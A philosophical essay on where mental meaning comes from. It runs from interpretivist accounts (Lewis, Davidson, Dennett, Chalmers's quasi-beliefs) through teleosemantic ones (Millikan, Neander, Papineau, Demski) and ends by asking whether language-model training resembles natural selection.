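None of this proves that original meaning exists, since someone could conclude that nothing means anything. The argument also doesn't apply directly to theories on which meaning depends on how an observer could interpret a state, whether or not anyone does. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) reports William Child's distinction between two such views. On the first, having a belief consists in being suitably interpretable as having it. On the second, a thing has a belief if and only if it is suitably interpretable that way, but having the belief might consist in something else. Only the first view, which this report calls interpretivism, is meant to explain meaning.

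### A dictionary and a map

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave a well-known example of this kind of circle. Someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. She looks up one string of characters, finds others in the definition and looks those up in turn. She could do this forever without learning what any of them mean. If she already speaks another language, she may make some progress, as codebreakers do with ancient scripts, because she can guess what people are likely to have written about. In Harnad's harder version, she has to learn Chinese as her first language from the dictionary alone.

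The dictionary has meaning for people who read Chinese, so the example is directly about how a learner could get at meaning, not where meaning comes from. But it shows why adding an interpreter may not help. A definition conveys meaning only to someone who understands its words. Likewise, the thought "this state means money" gives a state its meaning only if the thought is already about money. Harnad proposed connecting some symbols to the world through the senses instead of through more symbols. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein discuss the corresponding challenge to language models, which are trained on text about rainbows and hammers but have never seen a rainbow or held a hammer. They reject the challenge and think there is quite strong evidence that these models represent the world.

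People also compare beliefs to maps and the world to the territory. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of AI alignment, argues in *Teleosemantics!* that the comparison contains a hidden regress. A street map means something because people draw and read it, and they can do that only because they have beliefs. If those beliefs are maps too, someone inside the head must read them. Philosophers call this a homunculus fallacy, from the Latin for "little man", because it explains a person's ability by putting a smaller person inside who already has it.

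The natural reply is that a map matches its territory even if nobody reads it. Demski asks what kind of match this is. If the map carries information about the territory, he thinks the probabilities involved must be somebody's. If pieces of the map correspond to pieces of the world, somebody must have divided the world into pieces. This seems too quick. An engineer who checks a battery gauge 1,000 times can count how often a low reading goes with a low charge, whatever she expected to find. She has to choose which occasions to include, but that choice doesn't determine the count.

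Demski has a stronger objection to the idea that a map is about whatever it fits best. Maps can fit things by accident. There is also the case of a blindfolded woman who believes she is in London when she is in Paris. She may have a detailed mental map of her surroundings that is entirely wrong. If we slide her map around until it fits, it will come to rest on London, where it is accurate. But she is thinking about the streets around her, and she is mistaken about them. Someone could reply that years of more accurate beliefs connect her thoughts to the place where she really is. Demski doubts that this would always work, and he dislikes making the meaning of one corner of a map depend on all the others. If someone short of paper writes a love letter on a map, we would not expect the letter's meaning to depend on the streets around it. (His own solution, that a symbol means what something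 has optimised it to reflect, is a theory of function.)

### Lewis's imaginary interpreter

*Radical Interpretation* (Lewis, 1974) offers a clear way to do without an observer. Lewis imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and have to work out from these what he believes, desires and means. The facts include how he moves, what light and sound reach him, what he is made of, what has happened to him and how he would respond to other circumstances.

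But Lewis is not asking how anyone could manage this. His question is "how do the facts determine these facts?", and he says that the imaginary interpreter is only a way of dramatizing it. Without her, there would still be the physical facts and the constraints that connect them with Karl's beliefs. Lewis suggests six, which he thinks belong to our common-sense theory of people:

- Charity: Karl believes and desires what he ought to, with allowances for evidence and training that may have misled him.
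- Rationalization: his beliefs and desires give him good reasons for the way he behaves.
- Truthfulness: he and the people he talks to try to speak truly and expect the same of one another. If "Ionlay!" means that a lion is present, Karl wants to avoid saying it unless there is a lion, and he expects a lion when he hears it.
- Generativity: a finite and preferably simple set of rules gives the meanings of his sentences.
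- Manifestation: what he says, or could be prompted to say, is normally what he believes.
- Triangle: his beliefs and desires are the same whether we express them in his language or in ours.

On this view, Karl means what he does because a certain assignment of beliefs, desires and meanings fits the constraints. The assignment fits even if nobody has interpreted him, so the regress does not start.

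Lewis's principle of charity may make the account depend on an observer again, however, because it explains what Karl ought to believe by what we believe, or would have believed in his place. Lewis imagines someone protesting that this is only our opinion, and answers, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" That is good advice for an investigator, but Lewis has said that he isn't advising investigators. If our beliefs help determine Karl's, we still need to explain what determines ours.

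His improved version of the principle requires a single method of learning from experience that would lead from our evidence to roughly our beliefs, and from Karl's evidence to roughly his. If we apply this to ourselves, it requires only that some method leads from our evidence to our beliefs. Almost any beliefs would pass, since some method, however peculiar, would always produce them. A defender could drop the reference to us and say that people believe roughly what their evidence supports. This constraint applies to everyone equally, but it assumes that there are facts, independent of anyone's opinion, about what evidence supports.

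It is also unclear whether the constraints leave only one interpretation. Suppose Karl takes an umbrella on a cloudy morning. The table gives two explanations for his choice, with invented numbers for how much he would mind each outcome.

| Karl's probability of rain | What he does | Cost if it rains | Cost if it stays dry | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | takes the umbrella | 4 | 4 | 4 |
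| 50% | leaves it at home | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 25% | takes the umbrella | 8 | 2⅔ | 4 |
| 25% | leaves it at home | 20 | 0 | 5 |

Both explanations make taking the umbrella the rational choice, by the same margin. The method works for any set of choices. Suppose an interpretation gives each possible situation s a probability p(s), and gives action a the value u(a, s) in that situation. A rational Karl chooses the action with the greatest sum of p(s) × u(a, s) over all situations. If we replace these probabilities with any others, q(s), none of them zero, and multiply each value by p(s)/q(s), every sum stays the same. His behaviour therefore fits the new interpretation just as well.

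Rationalization therefore gives no reason to prefer either explanation. Charity might, because the second explanation implies that Karl minds carrying an umbrella three times as much in the rain as in dry weather, which would be a strange preference. But the choice would then depend mostly on charity, the constraint whose standing is least clear.

Lewis can accept some indeterminacy because he assumes only that physically identical people cannot differ in their beliefs, desires or meanings. If two interpretations are equally correct for Karl, they are equally correct for his physical double. But Lewis did not expect to find two perfect and substantially different solutions, and said that proof of two would show that a constraint was missing. His hope is reasonable, but it gives no reason to think that such a constraint exists. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) admitted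 that he had posed the problem too individualistically, as if Karl were unique. Facts about others of Karl's kind might narrow the choice.

### Davidson's shared world

Stalnaker points out in *Lewis on intentionality* that Lewis's paper began as a response to Davidson. Davidson's interpreter starts by knowing which sentences a speaker holds true, and has to work out at the same time what they mean and what the speaker believes. If Karl agrees to "Ionlay!" whenever there is a lion, the word may be about lions, or it may be about goats and Karl mistakes lions for goats. Charity favours the interpretation on which he is mostly right. Davidson thought interpreters had to be charitable, because unless we find a speaker mostly right by our own standards, we have no reason to say that he believes anything.

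In later work, he gave the shared world a larger role. Suppose a teacher and a pupil both react to a table and to each other's reactions. The causes of the pupil's reaction include light and nerve signals, but the causal chains behind the two people's reactions meet at the table. This explains well why the pupil's word is about the table and not the light.

Davidson's account does less to stop the regress. Two robots could react to the same charging dock and to each other's signals, and the causal chains behind their reactions would meet at the dock. If that is enough for meaning, causes explain it and interpretation is unnecessary. If it is not enough because the teacher and the pupil must also understand each other, we still need to explain their understanding. Davidson accepted this. He held that thought and communication depend on each other, and did not claim to explain either in simpler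 terms. His position is consistent, but the circularity in the case of Ann and Bill remains.

He did not expect a single correct interpretation either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes the general view that we have to study meaning from an observer's standpoint and that there is no unique, correct way to determine it. Davidson compared the alternatives to Fahrenheit and Celsius, which give different numbers for the same temperature. The comparison is persuasive if two interpretations differ only in how they describe the same facts, but it does not help with the robot's battery gauge. If a low reading means that the voltage is low, it is correct in a freezing garage, but if it means that the charge is low, it may be wrong there.

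### Dennett's patterns

A person playing chess against a computer can try to predict its moves in three ways, which Dennett calls stances. She can take the physical stance and follow the currents in its circuits, or take the design stance and study its program. Or she can take the intentional stance, which means assuming that the computer wants to win and knows the rules and the position, and so expecting it to make a good move. In practice, the intentional stance is often the only one she can use. In an early account, Dennett says that whether something counts as an intentional system depends on how someone tries to explain and predict what it does. This sounds a lot like the theory that the regress argument attacks.

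Dennett later put more weight on the patterns that such predictions rely on. Chess computers with very different parts will all move a threatened queen, and someone who followed only their electrical currents would miss what they have in common. The pattern exists whether or not anyone notices it. Yet Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, quote a starker passage, in which Dennett sketches what he saw as an emerging consensus that strictly speaking there are no beliefs or desires, although talk of them is "practically indispensable". But such talk can be practically indispensable only to someone with purposes, and on this view purposes do not strictly exist either.

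The philosopher Marc Slors objects that Dennett does not explain what it is to adopt the intentional stance. A player who treats a computer as wanting to win must have and apply the concepts of wanting and believing. So adopting the stance already requires states with content. Slors also takes Dennett to hold that beliefs and desires as such cannot exist unless someone ascribes them, even though something objective in the behaviour makes the ascription correct.

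Dennett could reply that the pattern alone is enough for belief and that the stance only helps people notice the pattern. That removes Slors's objection, but Dennett must then specify which patterns are enough. If he says that the stance is part of what makes something a believer, the objection seems fatal, because the player would have beliefs only if someone took the stance towards her.

Slors tries to repair the theory with an idea from Daniel Hutto and Glenda Satne. A frog that flicks its tongue at a fly is directed at the fly because natural selection made it respond that way, whether or not anyone says so. Hutto and Satne deny that the frog represents the fly as food, or as anything else. They think content came later, as human social practices developed from this simpler directedness and people learned to ascribe beliefs to one another. The explanation needs the series of interpreters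 to end, and this would end it with creatures that nobody had to interpret. But it would still have to explain how being directed at a fly led to having thoughts about it that could be false. Slors thinks cultural evolution could explain this in principle, but perhaps not yet in practice.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, points out that if we call something an agent because the intentional stance reliably predicts its behaviour, we can still ask why the stance works. Shah is concerned with arguments that an AI system might pursue dangerous goals in situations unlike any that people have observed. Successful predictions in familiar situations do not explain why the same predictions should hold in those new ones. Shah thinks we need to know how the system works, what its training tends to produce or what the observed trends are to explain that.

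A better test would require an interpretation to predict behaviour in new situations as well as old ones, but Shah can still ask why an interpretation passes it. Suppose a chess program protects its queen because one of its parts registers threats and influences the choice of move. That part seems more relevant to whether the program represents the threat than our success at predicting the move.

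In lecture notes, Butterfill argues that Dennett's strategy also provides no way to identify false beliefs or failures of rationality. It distinguishes one person's beliefs from another's by little more than where they are and what they biologically need. It could therefore assign the same beliefs to two commuters on the same platform, even if one of them wrongly thinks it is not yet eight o'clock. Lewis's version handles this better because it takes account of the evidence each commuter has had. Dennett also accepts that two interpretations could fit someone's behaviour equally well, and he thinks no deeper fact would then decide between them.

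### Alice, Bob and a coin

Demski has a mathematical version of what it is to treat something as a belief. Suppose that Alice's probability for an event E, once she learns that Bob gives it probability p, is also p:

P_Alice(E | P_Bob(E) = p) = p

Alice then endorses Bob's belief about E. Demski uses a coin that Bob has looked at and Alice has not. Before Bob looks, they both give heads a probability of 0.5. Add some invented numbers, and suppose Alice thinks that Bob sees a coin correctly 99 times in 100 and will be 99% sure of whichever side he seems to see. If she learns that he gives heads 0.99, her own probability becomes:

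(0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 0.99

So she endorses his belief. If she thought he misread one coin in ten, the same calculation would give 0.9, so she would not adopt his figure. Endorsement need not be mutual. Bob does not endorse Alice's belief, because he learns nothing about the coin from hearing that she gives heads 0.5.

The formula leaves a step implicit. Alice first learns about some physical state of Bob, such as a pattern in his brain. Suppose this state, g, normally occurs when he sees heads. Before Alice can treat g as a probability for heads, she has to translate it.

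| What Alice takes g to be | Her own probability, given g | Does she endorse it? |
|---|---|---|
| 99% confidence that the coin shows heads | 0.99 | yes |
| 99% confidence that the coin shows tails | 0.01 | no |
| 99% confidence that light from a head is reaching Bob's eyes | 0.99 | yes |

Alice's beliefs about how g is connected with the coin rule out translating g as tails. But they allow her to translate it as being about either the coin or the light, because she expects the two to go together. Endorsement also does little to help her detect systematic error. If Bob reliably mistook heads for tails, Alice would endorse a translation that made him right about the coin, but not the one that made him wrong.

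Demski extends the definition from beliefs to choices. Alice sees Bob as pursuing a goal if she would copy his choice when pursuing that goal herself. A reader objected that children are plainly agents even though adults can do most things better. Demski replied that we could judge them from the standpoint of someone with less time or information.

This is clearly a better account of taking something to be a belief than talk of adopting a stance, because it states what Alice has to be disposed to do. But it does not explain how her own probabilities come to be about the coin. Demski says that he borrows the notion of belief from other theories for now, and he hopes that a more complete version of his own theory would supply it.

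### How many interpretations a system allows

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) examines how far behaviour alone can narrow the choice of interpretation. It supposes that a theorist knows how a system would respond to any series of inputs. The theorist interprets the system by imagining an environment that it "believes" it is in, together with an event that counts as success. The interpretation is permissible if the system's behaviour would give it the best possible chance of succeeding at least once in that imagined environment, whatever environment it is really in.

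They show that every system has at least one permissible interpretation, though it may be trivial. For example, the theorist can imagine an environment in which nothing the system does affects its chances of success. If the system is deterministic, so that it always does the same thing after the same history, she can also find an interpretation on which any other behaviour would have been worse. She does this by imagining that the system will lose any chance of success if it does anything else. On such an interpretation, a robot vacuum cleaner that always turns left at a wall "believes" that it could never succeed after a single right turn.

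Requiring the system's beliefs to change sensibly when it gets new information generally does not exclude such interpretations. McGregor and colleagues prove that if an interpretation is permissible now, a version of it updated by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, will be permissible at the next step. The update has to assume that the system has not yet succeeded, since after one success its actions no longer matter. The result holds for systems without memory limits but can fail for some systems with them.

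They regard the large number of interpretations as a strength, because they treat interpretation as optional. They also admit that their framework cannot identify which interpretations are more natural or useful, although that is central to Dennett's idea. It also cannot distinguish believing that a jar contains seven biscuits from believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49. Lewis can also draw on Karl's internal workings and history, so these results don't refute him, but they do suggest that rational behaviour rules out few interpretations without constraints like charity. Demski's Alice is more selective too, because she considers how Bob's states are connected with the actual coin.

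*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that whether something is an agent depends on a frame of reference. It starts from a definition on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals and adapts its behaviour to pursue them. We have to make a choice before we can apply each condition. We could treat a person holding a stick as one system, or leave the stick out. We could say that a broken thermostat stuck at 20° has the goal of setting the temperature to 20°, and that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs may count as adaptive because its outputs vary, or as non-adaptive because the rule never changes.

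Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof for later work. They call the choice of frame arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than the examples support. A passenger walking through a moving train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the ground, but anyone can measure both. If agency were relative only in this way, there would be no regress.

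However, to measure a passenger's speed we need only something to measure it from, whereas the frame for identifying an agent includes a principle about which goals are meaningful. Drawing on Dennett, they mention the possibility of choosing frames for their predictive or explanatory power. But if a frame were correct because it was useful to an observer, we would need to explain what makes the observer an agent with uses for predictions, and that explanation would also depend on a frame.

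Interpretivists could add conditions that exclude rocks and thermostats. *AI Wellbeing* distinguishes pure views, on which a system has a belief if it can be interpreted as having it, from supplemented views, on which this is sufficient only if certain background conditions hold. Some pure views may imply that thermometers have beliefs and desires. A supplemented view can avoid this, but the added condition may then explain more about why a system has beliefs than the interpretation does.

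### Quasi-beliefs

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers (2026) sets the dispute aside by introducing the term "quasi-belief". A system quasi-believes something if its behaviour can be interpreted, under an appropriate scheme, as the behaviour of a system that believes it. He defines quasi-desires in the same way. Interpretivists offer this condition as a theory of belief, but Chalmers uses it only to define his own term. A language model may therefore have quasi-beliefs whether or not it really believes anything.

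Attributing quasi-beliefs to a model is useful in practice. A programmer may want to know whether a model takes itself to be writing code for Linux or Windows, since this affects which libraries the code will use. She can ask what the model quasi-believes without first deciding whether it has a mind. The regress is not a problem for her, because she can rely on her own understanding of the code, and the definition is not meant to explain where that understanding comes from.

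Researchers can also test how well the description predicts a model's responses. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, inferred a single number from a model's outputs, treated it as a degree of belief and tested whether an observer could use it to predict the model's responses to new prompts. They concluded that highly capable models are usefully described as holding beliefs, and that predictability generally followed overall trends in capability. This result does more than redescribe answers the researchers had already seen, but it does not explain why the number predicts new ones.

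In a passage that Congdon quotes in a blog post, Chalmers concedes that quasi-beliefs are "cheap". A Roomba with a map can be interpreted as believing that an apartment has a certain layout and wanting to cover it. Congdon adds that ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, could have a quasi-desire to know more about the person typing. He also objects that a single instruction to play a villain can reverse a language model's quasi-beliefs, which makes the notion less useful. Chalmers thinks models are consistent enough for us to attribute many quasi-beliefs to them, though not in every domain. An actor's beliefs don't change when she plays a villain, so role play alone doesn't settle whether a model's quasi-beliefs are stable, but a model's beliefs out of character are harder to identify than an actor's.

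The term could mislead people into assuming that a model doesn't really believe something, when Chalmers's definition leaves that question open. Goldstein and Levinstein consider whether models' outputs are stable enough to be best explained by goals. They find suggestive evidence in how models behave in games, but consider the data still inconclusive.

The definition also leaves open what makes an interpretation scheme appropriate. (Chalmers's separate programme for reading attitudes from a network's internal states might narrow the choice.) When a robot's gauge reads low and the robot returns to its dock, we can interpret it as quasi-believing that its charge is low or that its voltage is low. An owner can use whichever interpretation helps her look after the robot, but she will not learn from it what the reading means to the robot, if anything.

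## Meaning as function

Teleosemantics tries to settle whether the robot's low reading is about charge or voltage by asking what the reading is for. *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics* describes the aim as showing how the internal states of a wholly physical agent could represent the world "as a matter of objective fact". If this works, premise 3 of the dilemma is false, because facts about the system's past determine the match that the observer was supposed to pick.

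The battery gauge's function comes from people, so teleosemantics relies on functions that arise without anyone's intentions. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive and have offspring, so only the pumping explains why there are still hearts. Most teleosemanticists hold that this makes pumping the heart's function. As Millikan puts it, the definition "looks to history rather than merely to present properties or dispositions". A diseased heart that cannot pump therefore still has the function of pumping, and this is how functions allow for error.

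In this sense, saying that a heart is "supposed to" pump describes its history and doesn't imply that anyone has broken a rule if it stops. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on teleological theories, we should also read Millikan's talk of biological "purposes" as a metaphor. If nature literally had purposes, we would have to explain what made those purposes about anything, which would restart the regress.

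### Producers and consumers

Vervet monkeys in Kenya give different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. When they hear the leopard call they run into trees, at the eagle call they look up, and at the snake call they look down. David Papineau, who developed his own version of teleosemantics at the same time as Millikan, uses these calls to illustrate her account. For the eagle call, it goes like this:

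1. A producer makes a sign. Here the producer is a monkey that sees something and calls.
2. A consumer uses the sign. The monkeys that hear the call look up.
3. This use helped the consumer's ancestors often enough to explain why it persists. Monkeys that looked up sometimes escaped and left offspring.
4. The sign means the condition that had to hold for the use to help in that way. Looking up helped when there was an eagle about, so the call means that there is an eagle about.

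Millikan calls the condition in step 4 a Normal condition, with a capital N because it need not be usual. In one of her examples, a beaver splashes its tail on the water and the beavers nearby dive. Suppose that a beaver loses 1 unit of food every time it dives, and that staying at the surface when there is a predator is as bad as losing 100. If p is the probability of a predator given a splash, diving is better on average when 100p > 1, or p is above 1%. So natural selection could favour diving even if 95% of splashes were false alarms, and the splash would still mean danger. This case is harder for Dretske's theory, because his strict notion of indication allows no false alarms while a state is acquiring its function.

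This is also how Millikan's theory allows for error. If a falling branch startles a beaver into splashing, the others dive even though there is no danger. On the crude causal theory, the splash would mean "danger or a branch". On Millikan's theory it still means danger, because avoiding branches is no part of why beavers dive.

A zoologist might notice that the beavers splash whenever her colleague's boat arrives, and start putting the kettle on when she hears them. The splash is a useful sign of the boat for her, but it does not mean that to the beavers. She could be wrong about what it means to them, and could correct herself by finding out what diving did for their ancestors. None of the four steps depends on the theorist's interests.

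But "for the consumer" may mean less than it seems to. Millikan applies the same account inside a single animal, where the producer might be the visual system and the consumer a mechanism that catches prey, which need not be able to think. According to the encyclopedia's entry, teleological theories also do not usually try to explain how anyone grasps a meaning or is conscious of it. A state can have original meaning in Millikan's sense, and guide what an animal does, even if it is unclear whether the meaning is available to the animal.

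On this account, the robot vacuum cleaner's low reading means low charge, not low voltage. The gauge produces the reading, and the steering uses it to send the robot to the dock. Docking helps when the charge is low, but achieves nothing when a full battery's voltage is low only because the battery is cold. The reading's meaning still derives from the robot's designers, but a frog has no designer, so the meaning of its internal states cannot derive from one.

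### What the frog's eye represents

A frog snaps its tongue at anything small, dark and moving that crosses its field of view. A state in its visual system triggers the snap, and philosophers have argued for decades about what that state means. The main proposals differ on when the frog is wrong.

| What the frog snaps at | If the state means "fly" | If it means "frog food" | If it means "small, dark, moving thing" |
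|---|---|---|---|
| a fly | right | right | right |
| an edible beetle | wrong | right | right |
| a small lead pellet rolling past | wrong | wrong | right |
| an experimenter's hand | wrong | wrong | wrong |

(Frogs with damage to a part of the brain called the thalamus really do try to catch experimenters' hands.)

Fodor argued that natural selection cannot determine whether the frog's detector represents flies or small, dark, moving things. Suppose that the small, dark, moving things in the frog's pond were always flies. If snapping at flies helped frogs survive, snapping at small, dark, moving things helped them equally. We can describe the detector's function either way, and if its content depends on the description we choose, the theory has not given an objective account of that content.

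The standard reply is that selection depends on causes. The heart's pumping and thumping also occurred together, but only the pumping helped the animal survive. This reply is correct, but it does not settle the frog's case, because every link in a chain of causes helps to explain why frogs have the detector. The detector responded to small, dark, moving things, which helped the frog catch them, which fed it, which helped it reproduce.

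Millikan thinks the frog's sensory state represents food, because the mechanism that catches prey contributed to its own survival only when there was something nutritious where the frog snapped. A beetle would have done as well as a fly. Karen Neander thinks the state represents a small, dark, moving thing. On her view, a sensory system has the function of responding to certain causes, and its states represent those causes. A frog's eye reacts to a pellet just as it reacts to a fly. No frog's eye has ever been sensitive to nutrition, so selection cannot have favoured that sensitivity.

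Neander also has to explain why the state isn't about the pattern of light on the frog's retina, which lies between the fly and the state. She adds that if selection favoured responses to both a distant cause and a nearer one, the state represents the distant cause when responding to the nearer one was a means of responding to the distant one, and not the other way round. The frog responds to the fly by responding to the light, so the state is about the thing that reflects the light.

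Pietroski (1992) invented a story that makes Millikan's answer look odd. The kimu are colour-blind creatures until a mutation gives some of them a brain state caused by red things. These kimu enjoy the state, and climb the nearest hill every morning to see something red. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, so the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the state means roughly that there are fewer snorf this way. Yet a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and would eagerly walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. On Neander's theory, the state means red.

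Millikan accepts the result. She argues that a state can represent a property that does not cause it, since a tortoise cannot see that something is nutritious and could hardly think of it as food otherwise. That seems right in general. Neander intends her theory only for sensory states, and it cannot explain thoughts about tomorrow, which has never caused anything. But reading the kimu's state as "red" explains why it walks towards the flag, and reading it as "fewer snorf" does not. Millikan's conditions may also be too demanding. Infected flies never benefited frogs, so critics ask why the frog's state doesn't mean "uninfected food".

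Choosing between Millikan and Neander gives the observer only a small role, because both rely on facts about frogs that don't depend on who is looking. Food explains why snapping benefited frogs, while size, colour and movement explain what triggered it. Theorists choose only which of these to call the meaning. Neander bases her choice partly on which description suits the science of vision. That is an observer's reason, but the choice is much narrower than premise 3 requires. The candidate meanings for the frog all concern the thing in front of its tongue, whereas any probabilities could be made to fit Karl's umbrella. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, Millikan makes this point against Dennett. She grants that what selection favoured is often indeterminate, but calls the indeterminacies "local, not holistic".

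Papineau is willing to leave the frog's state indeterminate because he thinks frogs lack separate beliefs and desires. This is reasonable for frogs, since a frog needs food but cannot tell food from a pellet, and so neither answer is clearly right from the frog's perspective. But a person can think that a mushroom is red without thinking that it is poisonous, and a theory of human thought has to distinguish these two thoughts.

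### New thoughts

According to the encyclopedia's entry, the most serious objection to teleosemantics is that it struggles to explain sophisticated thoughts, such as thoughts about quarks. Quarks affected all our ancestors, but they did so everywhere and all the time, so nobody gained an advantage by keeping track of them.

Papineau starts from desires. A desire for food has the function of getting us food. If this desire and a belief together send someone to the fridge, the belief is true if there is food in the fridge. However, people also want things nobody has wanted before. The entry's example is a desire to dance around a magnolia tree wearing two carrots for horns. This desire has no history of success, so its meaning would have to come from the older concepts that make it up.

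Millikan uses a different idea. An octopus can produce a camouflage pattern that no octopus has produced before, and the pattern has the function of hiding it on that particular seabed, because the mechanism behind it has the function of producing camouflage. She thinks that mechanisms for learning can give new concepts a function in the same way. This is promising for concepts of faces and animals, but nobody has yet shown in detail how it would work for democracy or quarks. (Other naturalistic theories have not managed it either.)

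### Swampman

In 1987 Davidson imagined standing in a swamp when lightning strikes a dead tree nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The Swampman moves into Davidson's house and seems to write articles on radical interpretation, and no one can tell the difference. But Davidson denied that the replica could recognise his friends or mean anything by its words, because it "never cognized anything in the first place". Millikan quotes this passage at the start of *On Swampkinds*.

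Teleosemantics also implies that, because Swampman has no ancestors, no part of him has a function and none of his brain states has a meaning. Many people find this incredible, since he would behave exactly as Davidson would have.

Dretske replied by imagining that a freak storm in a junkyard assembles a replica of his old Toyota Tercel, identical except that the needle where the fuel gauge should be doesn't move with the amount of fuel. The needle has no function that it could fail to perform, so it isn't broken, though we are tempted to say it is. Dretske thinks that if we should give up that judgement, perhaps we should also give up the judgement that Swampman has thoughts.

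Millikan and Neander compare their theories to the discovery that water is H₂O. The liquid on Twin Earth would fool anyone who knew no chemistry, but it would not be water. In the same way, if meaning turns out to be a certain kind of history, Swampman's states might seem meaningful to everyone without being meaningful. Biology already classifies some things by their history. For example, a stranger who looks exactly like a woman's son is not her offspring.

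Fodor objected that sciences should classify things by what they can do, and Swampman's brain can do whatever Davidson's could. That rule would have odd results in medicine, because doctors still count a dialysis patient's kidneys as kidneys even though they can't filter blood adequately.

These replies show that the theory is coherent, but the comparison with water depends on evidence that history explains meaning as well as molecular structure explains water. History explains how a state can be in error, but it is less clear that we need history to explain success. Swampman would find the door handle as reliably as Davidson did, and the present organisation of his brain would explain why. Some philosophers therefore explain meaning by a system's present stake in its own survival instead of its past.

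If Swampman is conscious and looks at a tomato, it will presumably seem to him that he is seeing something red, and that state seems to have content. Dretske denied that Swampman would be conscious. A teleosemanticist who disagrees has to say that how things seem to Swampman is neither accurate nor inaccurate. On either view, a historian who knew about the lightning could tell him that his thoughts were about nothing, however carefully he examined them. That makes the account objective, but it is hard to regard it as a description of his perspective.

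### Demski's version

In *Teleosemantics!*, Demski states the idea without biology. He proposes that a symbol means whatever some process has optimised it to reflect accurately. This gives meaning a direction, which correlation lacks. If a surveyor finds that a bridge on the map isn't in the town, she changes the map to match the town, which is why the map is about the town and not the reverse.

If the council builds the bridge because it appears on a drawing, the bridge is made to fit the drawing instead of the reverse. The drawing is then a plan, but plans are about things too. Demski's explanation therefore covers descriptions better than plans and desires. Papineau's approach seems more suitable for those. It holds that a desire is about the result it has the function of producing.

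Demski uses his definition to separate what words mean from what a listener can infer from them. Suppose someone blurts out "Your hair is a mess" from a simple urge to comment on what he sees. He chose his words to fit the hair, so they mean that the hair is a mess. The listener may also infer that he dislikes her, or that he feels close enough to tease her, but he did not choose the words to reflect either.

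A lie is harder to explain, because the liar chooses his words for their effect and not for their accuracy. Demski answers that members of the wider community correct one another's usage and try to expose lies, which keeps "I am very wealthy" connected with wealth even when a poor man says it. He concludes that we should draw some useful distinctions instead of looking for one account of what an utterance means. A word can mean one thing relative to a speaker's efforts at accuracy and another relative to the community's. For example, a detective may call a hunch a "theory", while scientists try to reserve the word for something better supported.

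This account makes meaning relative to an optimising process, but not necessarily to an observer. For example, people correct one another's words whether or not a linguist is listening. But it is hard to say what counts as optimising. Demski says that purpose is not a "physical" fact, and in his formal account an observer sees optimisation where she would endorse another system's choice. If that is all optimisation is, we still need to explain how the observer's own states have meaning.

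We could try to define purpose by causes alone. In the 1970s the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that Z is the function of X if and only if:

- Z is a result of X's being there, and
- X is there because it results in Z.

This definition is too broad. Suppose that a man grips a metal pole, and a current runs through him and prevents him from letting go. His grip persists because it lets the current through, so letting the current through would be its function. Wright later added that the result must be a "virtue", which in the case of natural selection means that it is adaptive. Others require selection, meaning that several variants existed and one lasted because of what it did. The man's grip had no competing variants, so under this requirement letting the current through is not its function.

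Selection in this sense needs no observer. Demski could use it to define "optimised", but his theory would then apply to fewer things, because a process would not count as optimising just because someone finds it helpful to see it that way.

### Keeping a signal tied to a distant thing

Demski equates teleosemantics with reference maintenance, the corrective work that keeps a signal connected with something far away. The robot in the freezing garage shows how this work can reveal what a signal is about. Its gauge gave false alarms because the cold lowered the battery's voltage. Suppose engineers add a thermometer so the robot can allow for the cold when it estimates the charge, and the false alarms stop. A low reading now always coincides with low charge, but it no longer appears whenever the voltage is low. The correction weakens the connection with voltage to protect the connection with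 charge, which would be strange if the reading were about voltage.

An outsider can use this as a test by disturbing a signal and seeing which connection the system restores. People who put on glasses that shift everything to one side miss when they first reach for a cup, but they soon adjust. They restore the match between their reach and the cup's position, while the image of the cup stays displaced on the retina.

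But not every change is a correction. If the engineers wired the thermometer backwards, the robot would adjust its estimate in the wrong direction. We can call this a fault only if we already know what the gauge is for. Reference maintenance is therefore good evidence of what a state has the function of tracking, but we still need an account of function.

### Training as selection

Language models have a history of adjustment, though they have no ancestors. In the first phase of training, each prediction of the next token brings a penalty, called the loss. It is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the right token, such as "way" after "every unhappy family is unhappy in its own". A probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3, and 0.5 gives about 0.7. Gradient descent then slightly changes the model's weights, the numbers that control its processing, in the direction that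 reduces the loss.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is enough like natural selection for teleosemantics to apply. Training tends to keep configurations of weights that reduce errors, much as natural selection keeps traits that increase fitness, and a configuration's function is whatever it did that reduced the loss. They acknowledge that mutations are random while gradient descent is always directed at lowering the loss, but they consider this irrelevant because both processes provide a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

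That seems right about randomness, but training also usually adjusts one network instead of choosing among many that reproduce. The encyclopedia's entry reports a proposal by Justin Garson that could help. Garson, who had connections in the brain in mind, proposes that selection requires only that some things last longer than others because of what they do. Even this does not fit perfectly, since gradient descent changes weights by small amounts instead of simply keeping some and discarding others.

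The selection must also be non-intentional, but engineers deliberately choose the training text and the loss. Their choices don't necessarily make every meaning inside a model derived. A farmer who breeds sheepdogs decides which dogs have puppies, but she doesn't decide what the states of their brains represent, and may never think about it. Engineers who want good predictions are more like her than like the engineers who connected the robot's gauge to its steering because they wanted the gauge to track the charge.

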